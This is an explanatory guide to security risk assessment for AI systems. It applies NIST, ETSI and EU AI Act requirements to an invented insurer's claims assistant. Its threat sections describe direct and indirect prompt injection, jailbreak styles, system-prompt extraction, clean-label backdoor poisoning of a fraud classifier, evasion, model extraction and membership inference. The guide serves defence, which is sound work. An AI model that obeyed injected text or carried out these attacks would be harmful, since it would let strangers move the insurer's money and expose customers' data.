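# Security risk assessment for AI systems: covering conventional and AI-specific threats together

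## What a security risk assessment is and what changes when the system contains AI

A security risk assessment is a structured examination of what could harm an organisation through one of its systems, how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. It helps the organisation decide whether to run the system, which protections to use and how much remaining risk to accept. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published instructions for these assessments in 2002 and replaced them in September 2012 with the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. The guide is older than today's language models, but its definitions apply to AI systems with little difficulty.

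An AI system is still software running on servers, so an intruder can get in with a stolen administrator password or through an unpatched flaw. It also contains a trained model, a program that learned its behaviour from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote, and this creates further routes to harm. NIST observes that harm usually comes from a series of events, and an attacker can reach some weaknesses only after exploiting others. This is probably the best reason to assess conventional and AI-specific threats together. For example, a criminal can steal an email password and then exploit a language model that obeys text in emails.

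### The basic vocabulary

A company's payroll system with no AI in it illustrates the basic terms. An *asset* is anything whose loss, theft, corruption or misuse would harm the organisation or the people it serves. The payroll database is an asset, and so is the company's reputation, since NIST counts intangible things too. A *threat* is something that could harm an asset, and a usable description includes who or what causes it, how, and to what effect. For example, a criminal tricks a payroll clerk into revealing a password, changes the bank details of forty employees and collects their salaries. NIST's list of causes also includhuman error, equipment failure and natural disasters. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat can exploit. Here, the payroll login requires only a password.

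Risk combines likelihood and impact. *Likelihood* is the chance that a threat leads to harm within a stated period, such as the next year. NIST builds it from two estimates, the chance that somebody tries and the chance that the attempt does damage. If criminals send trick emails to payroll clerks every month, an attempt is almost certain, so the likelihood depends mainly on how often a clerk falls for one. *Impact* is the size of the harm, which in this example could be forty salaries that the company has to pay twice.

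A *control* is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of an attack, such as a phone call to every employee whose bank details change. *Residual risk* is what remains once the controls are in place, such as the chance that the clerk who makes the calls is working with the thief. Attackers also respond to controls by waiting, picking a less protected target or changing their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. An estimate of residual risk is therefore too low if it assumes that the attacker will keep trying the blocked route.

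### The usual sequence

NIST divides the work into preparing for the assessment, conducting it, communicating the results and maintaining them over time. It places the choice of controls outside the assessment, in a separate activity called risk response. Organisations that want the exercise to end in a decision run the two together, and the combined sequence goes roughly like this:

1. Set the scope: which system, over what period, and which decision the results have to support.
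2. List the assets.
3. Find the threats, and the vulnerabilities each would exploit. An assessor can start from threats, from assets or from known weaknesses. NIST warns that the starting point can bias the results, and suggests a second pass from a different one.
4. Rate each threat for likelihood and impact.
5. Choose controls for the risks that the organisation will not tolerate as they stand.
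6. Record what remains, and who accepted it.
7. Review the assessment as the system and its surroundings change.

NIST does not prescribe how formal a risk assessment must be, and it acknowledges that assessments are often "not precise instruments of measurement". The results depend on the method, the data and the skill of the assessors, and experts using loosely defined ratings can reach very different answers about the same system. Assessments also go out of date as systems and threats change.

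### An insurer's claims assistant

An invented example shows what AI adds. An insurer runs an assistant that handles customers' claims. The assistant is built on a language model that a supplier hosts on its own computers and the insurer reaches over the internet. It can search an index of policy documents and customer emails. A fraud classifier, which the insurer's staff trained on past claims, scores each claim for signs of dishonesty. The assistant also has tools that let it read the claims database and approve payments of up to 500 euros.

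Suppose a customer writes in about a broken window. The assistant looks up the policy wording and the customer's earlier emails in the index, reads the claim record and gets a score from the fraud classifier. If everything seems in order and the claim is for 500 euros or less, it approves the payment. Anything larger goes to a human claims handler. The assistant is an *agent* because it can act through tools as well as produce text.

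Much of the risk here is the same kind that the payroll company faces. Somebody could steal a handler's password or break into the database server. The sequence above works well for these threats.

### What a trained model changes

The fraud classifier learned its scoring rule from past claims, so reading the source code, an ordinary way to look for a flaw, reveals little about that rule. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) traces unintended changes in a model's output to the model itself, its inputs or its training data, and in each place the cause may be malicious or innocent. After a flood, for example, honest claims may look unlike any the classifier learned from. The assessor therefore needs to include the old claims records in the list of assets and search them for vulnerabilities.

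A conventional claims program treats a customer's email as data, so nothing in the email can change what the program does unless a programmer made a mistake. The language model receives the insurer's standing instructions, the policy wording and the email as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. This allows prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Databases had a similar weakness when text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers have a standard technique for keeping database commands and data apart, but no equally reliable technique exists for language models.

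Rating risks also gets harder, because a language model can respond differently to the same email. An attack that works one time in fifty will probably fail in a single test, but an attacker can send fifty emails. The assessor needs to estimate the attack's success rate from repeated trials, whereas in much conventional software one successful demonstration is enough to show that a flaw exists.

The supplier can also replace the model overnight while keeping the same internet address. The insurer's test results then apply to a product it no longer uses, even though the insurer has changed nothing. Suppliers of ordinary cloud software also change their products, but they can usually list what their programmers altered, whereas nobody can list everything that a retrained model does differently. Step seven of the sequence therefore matters more than it used to, and the insurer may not know when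 to take it.

### Who asks for these assessments

NIST wrote its guide for US federal agencies, to meet the requirements of the federal information security law, and encourages states, local governments and companies to consider using it. Business customers also ask for assessments when a supplier's failure would cause their own. In Europe, a technical standard and a law now create more specific demand for assessments of AI systems.

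The standard is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI. It is based on the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published that January, intending to take it to ETSI. ETSI issued a first version in April 2025 and adopted the European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw anything that conflicted with it.

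The ETSI document has 13 principles covering the life of a system from design to disposal. ETSI assigns nearly all of them to one or more of three parties. *Developers* create or adapt a model or system, *system operators* deploy and maintain it, and *data custodians* control permissions for the data and look after its integrity.

| Phase | Principle | Who mainly carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats | All three parties |
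| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, system operators |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, system operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, system operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | All three parties |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, system operators |
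| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | All three parties |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, system operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected parties | No general assignment; mostly system operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches | Developers, system operators |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, system operators |
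| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, system operators |

One organisation can hold several roles, and the insurer holds all three. It operates the assistant, has custody of the claims records and the index, and developed the fraud classifier. It is also the developer of the assistant as a whole, even though the supplier developed the language model inside it, because ETSI's definition of a developer covers anyone who creates or adapts a *system*. If the insurer saw itself only as a customer, it would overlook many of its duties.

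The roles matter most where one party knows something that another needs. If the model's supplier finds a threat it cannot resolve, it has to tell the insurer, which can then take the threat into account and has to tell its users. System operators then weigh cost and their own tolerance for risk when choosing controls. ETSI expects the risk that remains after these controls to be higher in AI systems.

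How much of this an organisation has to do depends on the words "shall" and "should". According to ETSI's *Requirements*, a page of advice for people who draft its documents, "shall" belongs only in texts that set requirements. "Should" is weaker. In the ETSI definition that von Niman (2007) copied to a mailing list on web security, it can mark a course of action that is "preferred but not necessarily required". Under the third principle, developers and system operators *shall* analyse threats and manage security risks, while their threat modelling (the structured description of possible attacks and defences) *should* address AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, which is tampering with training data. Read strictly, the analysis is compulsory and its AI-specific part is a recommendation. However, under a separate provision, an organisation that uses an external component, as the insurer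 does, *shall* assess its AI-specific risks.

Even "shall" requirements bind only those who have adopted the standard, by choice or by contract. A standard gains legal weight in the EU when the Official Journal cites it under a particular law. Products that follow it are then presumed to meet that law's requirements. The Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. Judging by this entry, a company that conforms to the standard has useful evidence of good practice, but no presumption that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

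That Act contains the legal duties, and two of its articles on high-risk systems bear directly on security assessment. Article 9 requires a risk management system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9 Risk Management System* reproduces the central wording, which describes a "continuous iterative process" that runs throughout the AI system's life and starts with the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI system must be tested before it reaches the market. The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, according to the text on the site of DATUREX, a Dresden data protection firm. Such thresholds suit systems whose outputs vary.

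Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, protective measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. To address conventional threats as well, providers should take account of the underlying ICT infrastructure, according to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles (Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act).

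As of December 2026, neither Article 9 nor Article 15 applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the EU product safety laws in Annex I. Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. They did not change the substance of either article.

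According to the same regulation's recitals, companies can, where appropriate, include an assessment of AI-specific risks in the risk management they already do, so they can cover both in a single exercise. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, also counts as meeting the regulation's own cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

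The claims assistant may not be high-risk. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and paying for broken windows seems to fall outside it. The insurer should get a legal opinion before relying on that reading. If the opinion confirms it, the insurer's reasons for doing the assessment are to protect its money and its customers and to meet its contractual commitments.

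### Two neighbouring assessments

NIST ties information security risk to losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a system can be unjust without any of them. Suppose the fraud classifier flags customers from one district twice as often as equally honest customers elsewhere. If nobody tampered with it and it works as its makers intended, a security assessor may have nothing to report, and the customers' grievance belongs in an assessment of fairness or social impact. But if a fraudster produced the same pattern by planting false records in the training data, the integrity of that data has failed and the assessor has a security failure to report.

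EU law only partly separates security risk assessment from the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain users of high-risk systems to carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment, which they may link to their data protection paperwork. But the Article 9 process also covers fundamental rights, as Future of Life Institute's *Recital 65* confirms, so a security assessment can supply much of what Article 9 requires but not all of it.

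Developers of very capable models also evaluate whether a model could help its users harm third parties, for example by building a weapon or breaking into somebody else's network. The insurer, by contrast, is assessing what somebody could do to the assistant, and through it to the claims data and the payment tool. The supplier needs the capability evaluation to rate the impact of one security threat, the theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because the more harm a model could help people do, the worse it would be if a thief copied them.

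## What counts as an AI asset and how to find them all

An assessor who leaves an asset off the list will probably never rate the threats to it. An *AI asset* is one that exists because the system contains a trained model. An assessor can identify these by imagining ordinary software doing the model's job. If the insurer replaced its claims assistant with a conventional program, it would still have a claims database and handlers with passwords, but it would no longer need the language model's standing instructions or the copy of past claims used to train the fraud classifier. The inventory needs both conventional and AI assets, because an attacker can reach one kind through the other.

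ETSI requires organisations to keep an inventory of assets, but its standard doesn't define "asset". Two companies could both claim to conform with very different lists, so it helps to start from an existing set of categories.

### Two ways to divide the assets

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework written at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, divides an AI system into four elements for selecting security controls. The *environment* is the infrastructure, network, computing power and storage. The *AI platform* is the operating system, application software and AI software. The *AI model* turns inputs into outputs, and *AI data* is the data used to train and tune it.

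They treat the four as a complete set, so every risk has to be addressed in at least one of them. This works well as a check, because an assessor worried about losing the fraud classifier has to ask who can reach the server, who can change the software that runs the classifier, and who can overwrite the model file.

It works less well for listing assets. The insurer's index of policy documents and customer emails is not training or tuning data, so it falls outside AI data even though the assistant searches it for every claim. It would count as storage in the environment, where it looks like any other collection of files. No element covers the supplier of the language model. Kressel and colleagues discuss connected data sources and supply chains in their section on threats, so only the headings leave them out.

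*AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), written for public bodies by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), divides AI assets into six classes and gives the main threats to each. The last column below shows where each class would fit among MITRE's four elements.

| Asset class | What it includes | Main threats listed | Closest system element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Personal, classified and commercial information, training datasets, logs | Data poisoning, model poisoning, model inversion, manipulation, theft | AI data for training sets, environment for the rest |
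| Identity and access management | User permissions, keys, service accounts, suppliers' support access | Prompt injection, model extraction, excessive agency | None of its own |
| Infrastructure, including models | Networks, servers, databases, backups, models | Stolen credentials, model inversion, model extraction, supply chain weaknesses | Environment, AI platform, AI model |
| AI agents | Agents, the software that coordinates them, their connectors and credentials | Manipulation through prompt injection or data poisoning, abuse, excessive agency | AI platform |
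| Operational processes | Service workflows, incident response, change management | System prompt leakage, data poisoning | None |
| Vendors | Outside suppliers, cloud services, third-party software | Model inversion, model extraction, supply chain attacks | None |

Model poisoning here means tampering with the model itself. Inversion means reconstructing training data from a model's answers, and extraction means copying a model by querying it many times. An agent has excessive agency if it has more freedom than its job requires.

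The Irish list is better at making people think beyond their own computer systems. A company that rents its language model depends heavily on a vendor, and a claims process can fail even when every server is running. But the classes overlap (service accounts appear under both identity and agents), and the threat column is unreliable for looking up the threats to a particular asset. For a fraud classifier, the infrastructure class lists inversion and extraction but not poisoning, which appears under data. The threat column also includes system prompt leakage, but no class lists the system prompt as an asset. NCSC-IE says that these are only some of the main threats and offers the classes as a starting point.

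The insurer could list its assets using the six classes, then check the list against the four elements. It will still have to add the system prompt and conversation memory from its own knowledge of the system.

### What to record about each asset

Under ETSI provision 5.2.1-1, developers, data custodians and system operators must keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how the assets depend on and connect to each other. Under provision 5.2.1-2, they must have processes and tools to track, authenticate and secure the assets and to control their versions. In practice, each record needs to give the asset's owner, version, origin, sensitivity, permissions and connections.

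The owner is whoever approves changes and answers questions about the asset. Kressel and colleagues point out that the provider and customer of an AI service usually split the security controls, and that the customer has to work out exactly which parts it inherits. The insurer's record for a hosted model should therefore name someone on its own staff as well as the supplier.

Records of version and origin matter most after something has gone wrong. ETSI requires developers to document where they got public training data, and recommends recording at least the source and the time of collection. If a developer learns that somebody poisoned a website in March, it can check whether it copied the site that month. ETSI also recommends a log of changes to system prompts.

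Each permission needs a justification as well as a description. ETSI allows an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and requires a risk assessment of those permissions.

A full record for the fraud classifier would list the fraud team as its owner, the date of the last training run as its version, and the file of past claims it was trained on as its origin. It would also give the classifier's sensitivity (which is harder to judge than it looks, as explained below), the people who can retrain it, and its connection to the assistant.

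### Where ordinary practice is enough

Companies already keep inventories of hardware and software, and much of that work also applies to AI systems. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through NIST's general cybersecurity framework line by line and adds comments about AI. The draft has one column for securing AI systems, one for using AI in cyber defence and one for resisting attackers who use AI. The claims assistant falls under the first column.

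For three of the seven asset management rows, which have the code ID.AM, that column has the comment "Standard cybersecurity practices apply". These rows cover inventories of hardware (ID.AM-01), of software and systems (ID.AM-02) and of suppliers' services (ID.AM-04). The other four have advice specific to AI:

- **Data flows (ID.AM-03):** Separate the network traffic of AI tools from that of people and of ordinary automated jobs, and watch the traffic around sources of models and datasets.
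- **Priorities (ID.AM-05):** Create new classifications for AI systems, since resources such as training data affect how vulnerable the system is.
- **Data inventories (ID.AM-07):** Record where data came from, and any changes that the training software makes to it in memory. The model learns from the altered data, which may differ from the file on disk.
- **Life cycle (ID.AM-08):** Maintain data quality throughout, because one system's mistakes can become another's training data.

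The conclusion about hardware seems right, but the one about software is harder to accept because, according to the same row, AI inside purchased systems can be difficult to identify. The draft also has a good list of what a software inventory should contain (models, programming interfaces, keys, agents, data, integrations and permissions), but the list is in the column on cyber defence, so an insurer that reads only the column on securing AI will miss it.

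Commenters on the draft found the phrase about standard practices ambiguous. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) explains that it marks places where AI does not materially change the work. Encrypting a model's weights, for instance, is no different from encrypting other stored data. NIST would prefer to write "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". This sounds more cautious, but NIST's preferred definition of it still describes the organisation's existing activities as sufficient. An alternative would have included a reminder to apply safeguards to AI components, their integrations and the channels through which they act, which is worth keeping for an agent that approves payments.

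These proposals date from April 2026. In November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's web page, still had only the December 2025 draft. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which US federal agencies have had to use in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026.)

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its bills of materials to see which of its programs contain that component. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

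The two common formats are CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both started with ordinary software and later added support for AI. A CycloneDX entry for a model can give its architecture, the datasets used to train and evaluate it, its measured performance and its known limitations. SPDX has separate sets of fields for models and for datasets, including how the data was collected and whether it contains sensitive personal information.

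The insurer can write a fairly complete bill of materials for the fraud classifier because its own staff built it. The bill can include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file. If anyone alters the file, its hash will no longer match the recorded one.

Kressel and colleagues recommend such documents but doubt how much protection they give. Software bills were not widely used when they wrote in April 2025. They are also unsure whether a bill helps when an attacker compromises the process that builds the software, as happened to the network software company SolarWinds, because the list of ingredients could still look normal.

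A hosted model is harder to check because the insurer never receives the weights and so cannot compute a fingerprint. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes only for the model components they make available to others. The insurer also cannot inspect the training data, and Kressel and colleagues say that vendors of commercial language models do not describe their training data well. It cannot see what filters or hidden instructions the supplier adds, or confirm that today's requests go to the same model as yesterday's. The buyer of a hosted model therefore has to take even a detailed bill of materials mostly on trust.

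The insurer should write "unknown" in the fields it cannot fill, so that nobody mistakes a gap for a clean result. Under ETSI's rules, a system operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and have controls that reduce it. It must also share that documentation with its users.

### Hard cases

**A system prompt** is a few pages of text, and it is an asset even if it contains no secrets, because an asset is also anything whose corruption would cause harm. Anybody who can edit the claims assistant's prompt can change the instructions it follows when it approves a payment. Companies also have trouble keeping these prompts private. NCSC-IE recounts how a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. The insurer should list the prompt as an asset, tightly restrict who can change it, and assume that customers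 will eventually read it.

**An agent's permissions** should have their own row, even though they look more like a property of other assets, such as the claims database and the payment system. Their misuse does harm directly, and if they are recorded only under those other assets, nobody sees them all together. An administrator may then add a permission that seems harmless without knowing what the agent can already do.

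**Stored conversation memory** resembles a log, which most companies already know how to handle, but the model reads it again. A false statement that gets into memory today can affect a decision next month, so the memory's integrity matters as well as its confidentiality. NCSC-IE describes an attack on confidentiality called EchoLeak, which researchers discovered in 2025. An email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send information from a user's earlier chats to an attacker. If the supplier keeps its own copy of the conversations, the insurer needs to record that copy as well.

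Kressel and colleagues argue that **a model trained on confidential records** is as sensitive as the records. Such models include the insurer's fraud classifier and language models that a company has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own data. They first consider a model that runs on the organisation's own computers. If the model does not change while it handles sensitive information, it cannot later leak that information as a result. If it does change, the organisation must assume that the information is now part of the model and give the model the same protection, because somebody may be able to extract the information with well-chosen queries.

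They then apply the Bell-LaPadula model, an established security rule under which sensitive information should not flow from a more secure environment to a less secure one. This is a problem for software teams, who usually build software in a lightly guarded development environment and then move it to a better guarded one for real use. If the insurer trains the classifier on real claims in the development environment, it breaks the rule before the model is moved. ETSI requires developers to keep non-public training data inside dedicated training and development environments with restricted access. Together, these rules mean the insurer's training environment needs about as much protection as the claims database.

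The weak point in the argument is the word "assume", because training on a record does not prove that anybody can extract it. A classifier that returns one score per claim reveals much less than a model that writes paragraphs, and a developer can also train with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record affects the model. ETSI asks only for "proportionate protections" where training data or weights could be confidential. The assumption still seems right as a default, since nobody can inspect a model's weights and confirm that a particular customer's record is absent. If the insurer wanted to sell its classifier to another company, it should treat the sale as though it were handing over the claims.

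The first half of the argument also covers less than it seems to. Even if a language model stays the same, the conversation memory stored beside it can fill up with medical details. With a hosted model, the insurer cannot check for itself whether the supplier trains on the insurer's text, so it has to look in the contract.

### Unapproved AI and AI inside purchased software

Everything so far assumes that the insurer knows which AI systems it has. *Shadow AI* is the use of AI tools for work without the organisation's approval, oversight or security review. A handler who pastes a claim letter into a free chatbot to translate it creates a flow of personal data that isn't recorded in any inventory.

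NCSC-IE surveyed Irish public bodies about shadow AI. It invited 77 people and got 12 replies, from eight government departments and four agencies. Four of the 12 were somewhat concerned and seven were very concerned, which gives the figure of over 90%. With so few replies, the share among all 77 could be anywhere from 14%, if everyone who did not reply was unconcerned, to 99%, if they were all concerned. The survey also did not measure how many staff use unapproved tools.

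In half of the organisations surveyed, only some staff had access to cloud-based language models, which may help explain the worry. NCSC-IE considers this sensible caution in some cases and, in others, a gap that increases exposure to shadow AI. Staff who see colleagues using a tool they cannot have may well find their own.

The insurer could use the traffic categories in the Cyber AI Profile to spot connections to well-known AI services in its network records, though Megas and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether external traffic comes from a person or a bot. Network monitoring also misses anything that staff do on their own phones. Expense claims and lists of browser extensions will reveal some of the rest. Asking staff probably works better, if they do not expect to be punished for answering. ETSI recommends encouraging employees to report security risks in AI systems. They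 will tell more to a manager who offers an approved alternative than to one who only forbids unapproved tools.

AI features inside purchased software are harder to spot, because nobody at the company decided to adopt them. A routine update to an email program may add a button that summarises messages, and from then on a language model processes customers' emails. The data may travel to the same addresses as before, so the network records look unchanged. In the Irish survey, five of the 12 respondents said that their organisation had not implemented AI embedded in existing software, but some of those organisations may have it without knowing.

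The insurer therefore has to ask its suppliers which features of each product use AI, which company runs the model, whether anybody trains on the data, and whether customers can switch the features off. The answers belong in the inventory beside the product's ordinary entry.

### The claims assistant's inventory

The table below lists the main assets of the claims assistant. It leaves out laptops, office networks and other equipment already in the insurer's inventory. The working copy would also record each asset's version.

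| Asset | AI asset? | Origin and owner | Sensitivity | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | Yes | Supplier; IT department manages the contract | High, because it decides on payments | Reads the system prompt, emails, index and memory; uses the assistant's permissions |
| System prompt | Yes | Claims department | Low secrecy, high need for integrity | Instructs the language model |
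| Search index | Yes | Policy documents and customer emails; claims department | Personal data | Takes in customer emails; supplies text to the language model |
| Conversation memory | Yes | Past exchanges with customers; claims department | Personal data | The language model writes to it and reads from it |
| Fraud classifier | Yes | Built in-house; fraud team | Same as the past claims | Learns from the training data; sends scores to the assistant |
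| Training data | Yes | Copy of past claims; fraud team | Personal data and suspicions of fraud | Comes from the claims database; shapes the classifier |
| Assistant's permissions | Yes | IT department grants them; claims department owns them | High, because misuse moves money | Read the claims database; approve payments of up to 500 euros |
| Key to the supplier's service | No | Supplier issues it; IT department | Secret | Lets the application server use the language model |
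| Application server | No | IT department | High, because all the data passes through it | Links the language model, index, memory, classifier and tools |
| Claims database | No | Claims department | Personal data | Serves the assistant and the handlers; supplies the training data |
| Payment system | No | Finance department | High, because it moves money | Accepts approvals from the assistant and the handlers |
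| Handlers' accounts | No | IT department | High | Can change claims and approve larger payments |

The key counts as conventional because a hosted program with no AI in it would need one too.

The connections column shows how a stranger could reach the insurer's money, which the rows don't show separately. Anyone can send the insurer an email. The email enters the index, the language model reads it, and the model can use the assistant's permissions to reach the payment system.

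In a second route, a thief uses a handler's password to alter records in the claims database. The fraud team later copies those records into the training data. The next version of the classifier is trained on them, so the thief changes how the insurer judges fraud without needing access to the classifier.

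## What makes a threat AI-specific

To classify a threat as AI-specific or conventional, an assessor has to look at how it works as well as what it harms. An intruder can copy the insurer's fraud classifier from a server exactly as they would copy a spreadsheet, which is a conventional threat to an AI asset. An attacker can also use an email to reach the payment system through the language model, which is an AI-specific threat to a conventional asset.

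### The replacement test

The thought experiment that identified the AI assets also works for threats. The assessor imagines replacing the model with ordinary software that does the same job equally well. Threats that would remain are conventional, while those that would disappear are AI-specific because they work through how a model learns from data or responds to inputs. The imagined software may not exist; for example, nobody has written rules that read a customer's letter as well as a language model does.

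The table applies this replacement test to twelve threats to the claims assistant.

| Threat | If ordinary software did the model's job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A thief logs in with a handler's stolen password | The password would still work | Conventional |
| An intruder exploits an unpatched flaw in the application server | The flaw would still be there | Conventional |
| Criminals flood the server with requests until it stops responding | The flood would still overwhelm it | Conventional |
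| An intruder copies the fraud classifier's file | The intruder could copy the program that replaced it | Conventional |
| A customer tells the assistant to ignore its rules | The program would store the sentence as data | AI-specific |
| An email in the search index contains instructions for the assistant | The program would display the email and do nothing else | AI-specific |
| A fraudster gets misleading claims into the training data | Old claims would not change the program's rules | AI-specific |
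| Somebody works out from fraud scores whose claims were in the training data | There would be no training data | AI-specific |
| A claimant arranges the details of a false claim to get a low fraud score | Written rules have gaps too, but not the quirks that a model learns | Both |
| A competitor copies the classifier by submitting claims and studying the results | Simple rules would be open to the same method | Both |
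| The assistant has a permission it does not need | The program would have it too, but would use it only where its code did | Both |
| An email sends the assistant into hours of costly work | A programming error could do this, but a sentence in an email could not | Both |

When a threat is both conventional and AI-specific, the assessor should split it and rate the parts separately. If an AI assistant has a permission it doesn't need, for example, the conventional part is an administrator's mistake, which an ordinary review of access rights would catch. The AI-specific part is that a stranger's email might lead the assistant to use the permission.

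### How the AI-specific threats work

Much of what follows comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user. A customer might tell the claims assistant that the insurer now pays for every broken window without checks, and the model may comply. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around the restrictions on what a model may produce. Some ask the model to play a character, and others use a rare language or an encoding that the model understands but its safety training did not cover. Crude requests can work too. In research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a few fixed queries, such as a request to repeat the whole conversation, recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for certain combinations of model and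 dataset.

In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need access to the system and only has to change something the model will read. A fraudster could email the insurer in March, and the assistant could retrieve that email from its index in May while handling someone else's claim. The victim is often the legitimate user. The attacker can put the instructions where people won't see them, or tell the model to open a second document containing the rest. An injected email could also tell the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book, and so spread like a worm.

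Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. A fraudster who wants to fool the insurer's classifier could file dozens of small, honest claims that all name the same obscure repair firm. The insurer's staff check the claims and mark them as honest. At the next training run, the classifier may learn to treat the firm's name as a sign of honesty. The fraudster then files a large false claim with the same firm on the invoice. This is a *backdoor*, a hidden association that stays inactive until the attacker supplies the trigger. It is also a *clean-label* attack, because the attacker did not have to falsify the records' labels. Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned records than other kinds, but they are more realistic because they assume less access.

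Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they list include Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to corrupt with millions of emails, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In all their cases, the developers kept updating the model with new data from outside. The insurer does the same whenever it retrains its classifier on recent claims.

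*Evasion* changes the input without changing the model. The attacker looks for a small alteration that changes the model's answer, such as a few marks that make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which alteration will work, while one without them can submit variations and watch the results. MITRE (2023) reports losses of more than $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system. A claimant can try something similar with the insurer's fraud classifier, but would have to file a claim for each attempt and would see only whether the insurer paid.

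*Model extraction* takes only school algebra in the simplest case. Suppose the fraud classifier were a logistic regression, a basic statistical model that turns facts about a claim, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, into a probability of fraud *p*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The model's secrets are the *n* weights and the constant *b*. Each query with a known claim and an exact score gives one linear equation, so with 30 facts per claim, 31 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for the weights and *b*. Large neural networks are much harder to extract. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible in general, so attackers aim for a copy that performs similarly, which they can then use to develop evasion attacks in private.

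*Model inversion* and *membership inference* target the training data. Vassilev and colleagues use "inversion" more narrowly than NCSC-IE does, to mean recovering a typical member of a class. For instance, an attacker might recover a face that resembles one person's training photographs, but not any of the photographs themselves.

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a model was trained on a particular record. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on. A common attack measures the error as −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below the average for that data. Suppose the average is 0.10. If the fraud classifier gives the correct verdict on a neighbour's old claim a probability of 98%, the error is about 0.02, so the attacker guesses that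 the claim was in the training data. At 80%, the error is about 0.22, so the attacker guesses that it wasn't. Such guesses are often wrong, but a correct one can do harm by itself, for instance by revealing that someone has a rare disease if the training data came from patients with that disease. Customers don't see the insurer's fraud scores, so this threat comes mainly from staff or from a company that bought the classifier.

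An agent's excessive permissions are a weakness rather than an attack. NCSC-IE divides them into too many functions, too much access and too much autonomy. The agent's permissions determine how much an attacker can achieve with an injected instruction. If the claims assistant can read every customer's record when it needs only the current claimant's, an injection could expose every record.

Runaway resource use, or "unbounded consumption", can happen with or without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe *energy-latency attacks*, which make a model do unusually heavy computation, and injected prompts that make it loop before it answers. The attacker's text can be very short, so a limit on the size of incoming emails would not stop the attack.

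### What the catalogues are built from

Vassilev and colleagues drew on published research, conversations with experts and their own studies. They sort attacks by whether the attacker wants to damage availability, integrity or privacy. For generative models they add misuse, which means getting around the restrictions on a model's output. They exclude attacks that resemble traditional ones and failures that no attacker caused. Their catalogue is probably the best of the three for explaining how an attack works. But much of the research took place in laboratories, so the catalogue may include attacks that criminals do not use.

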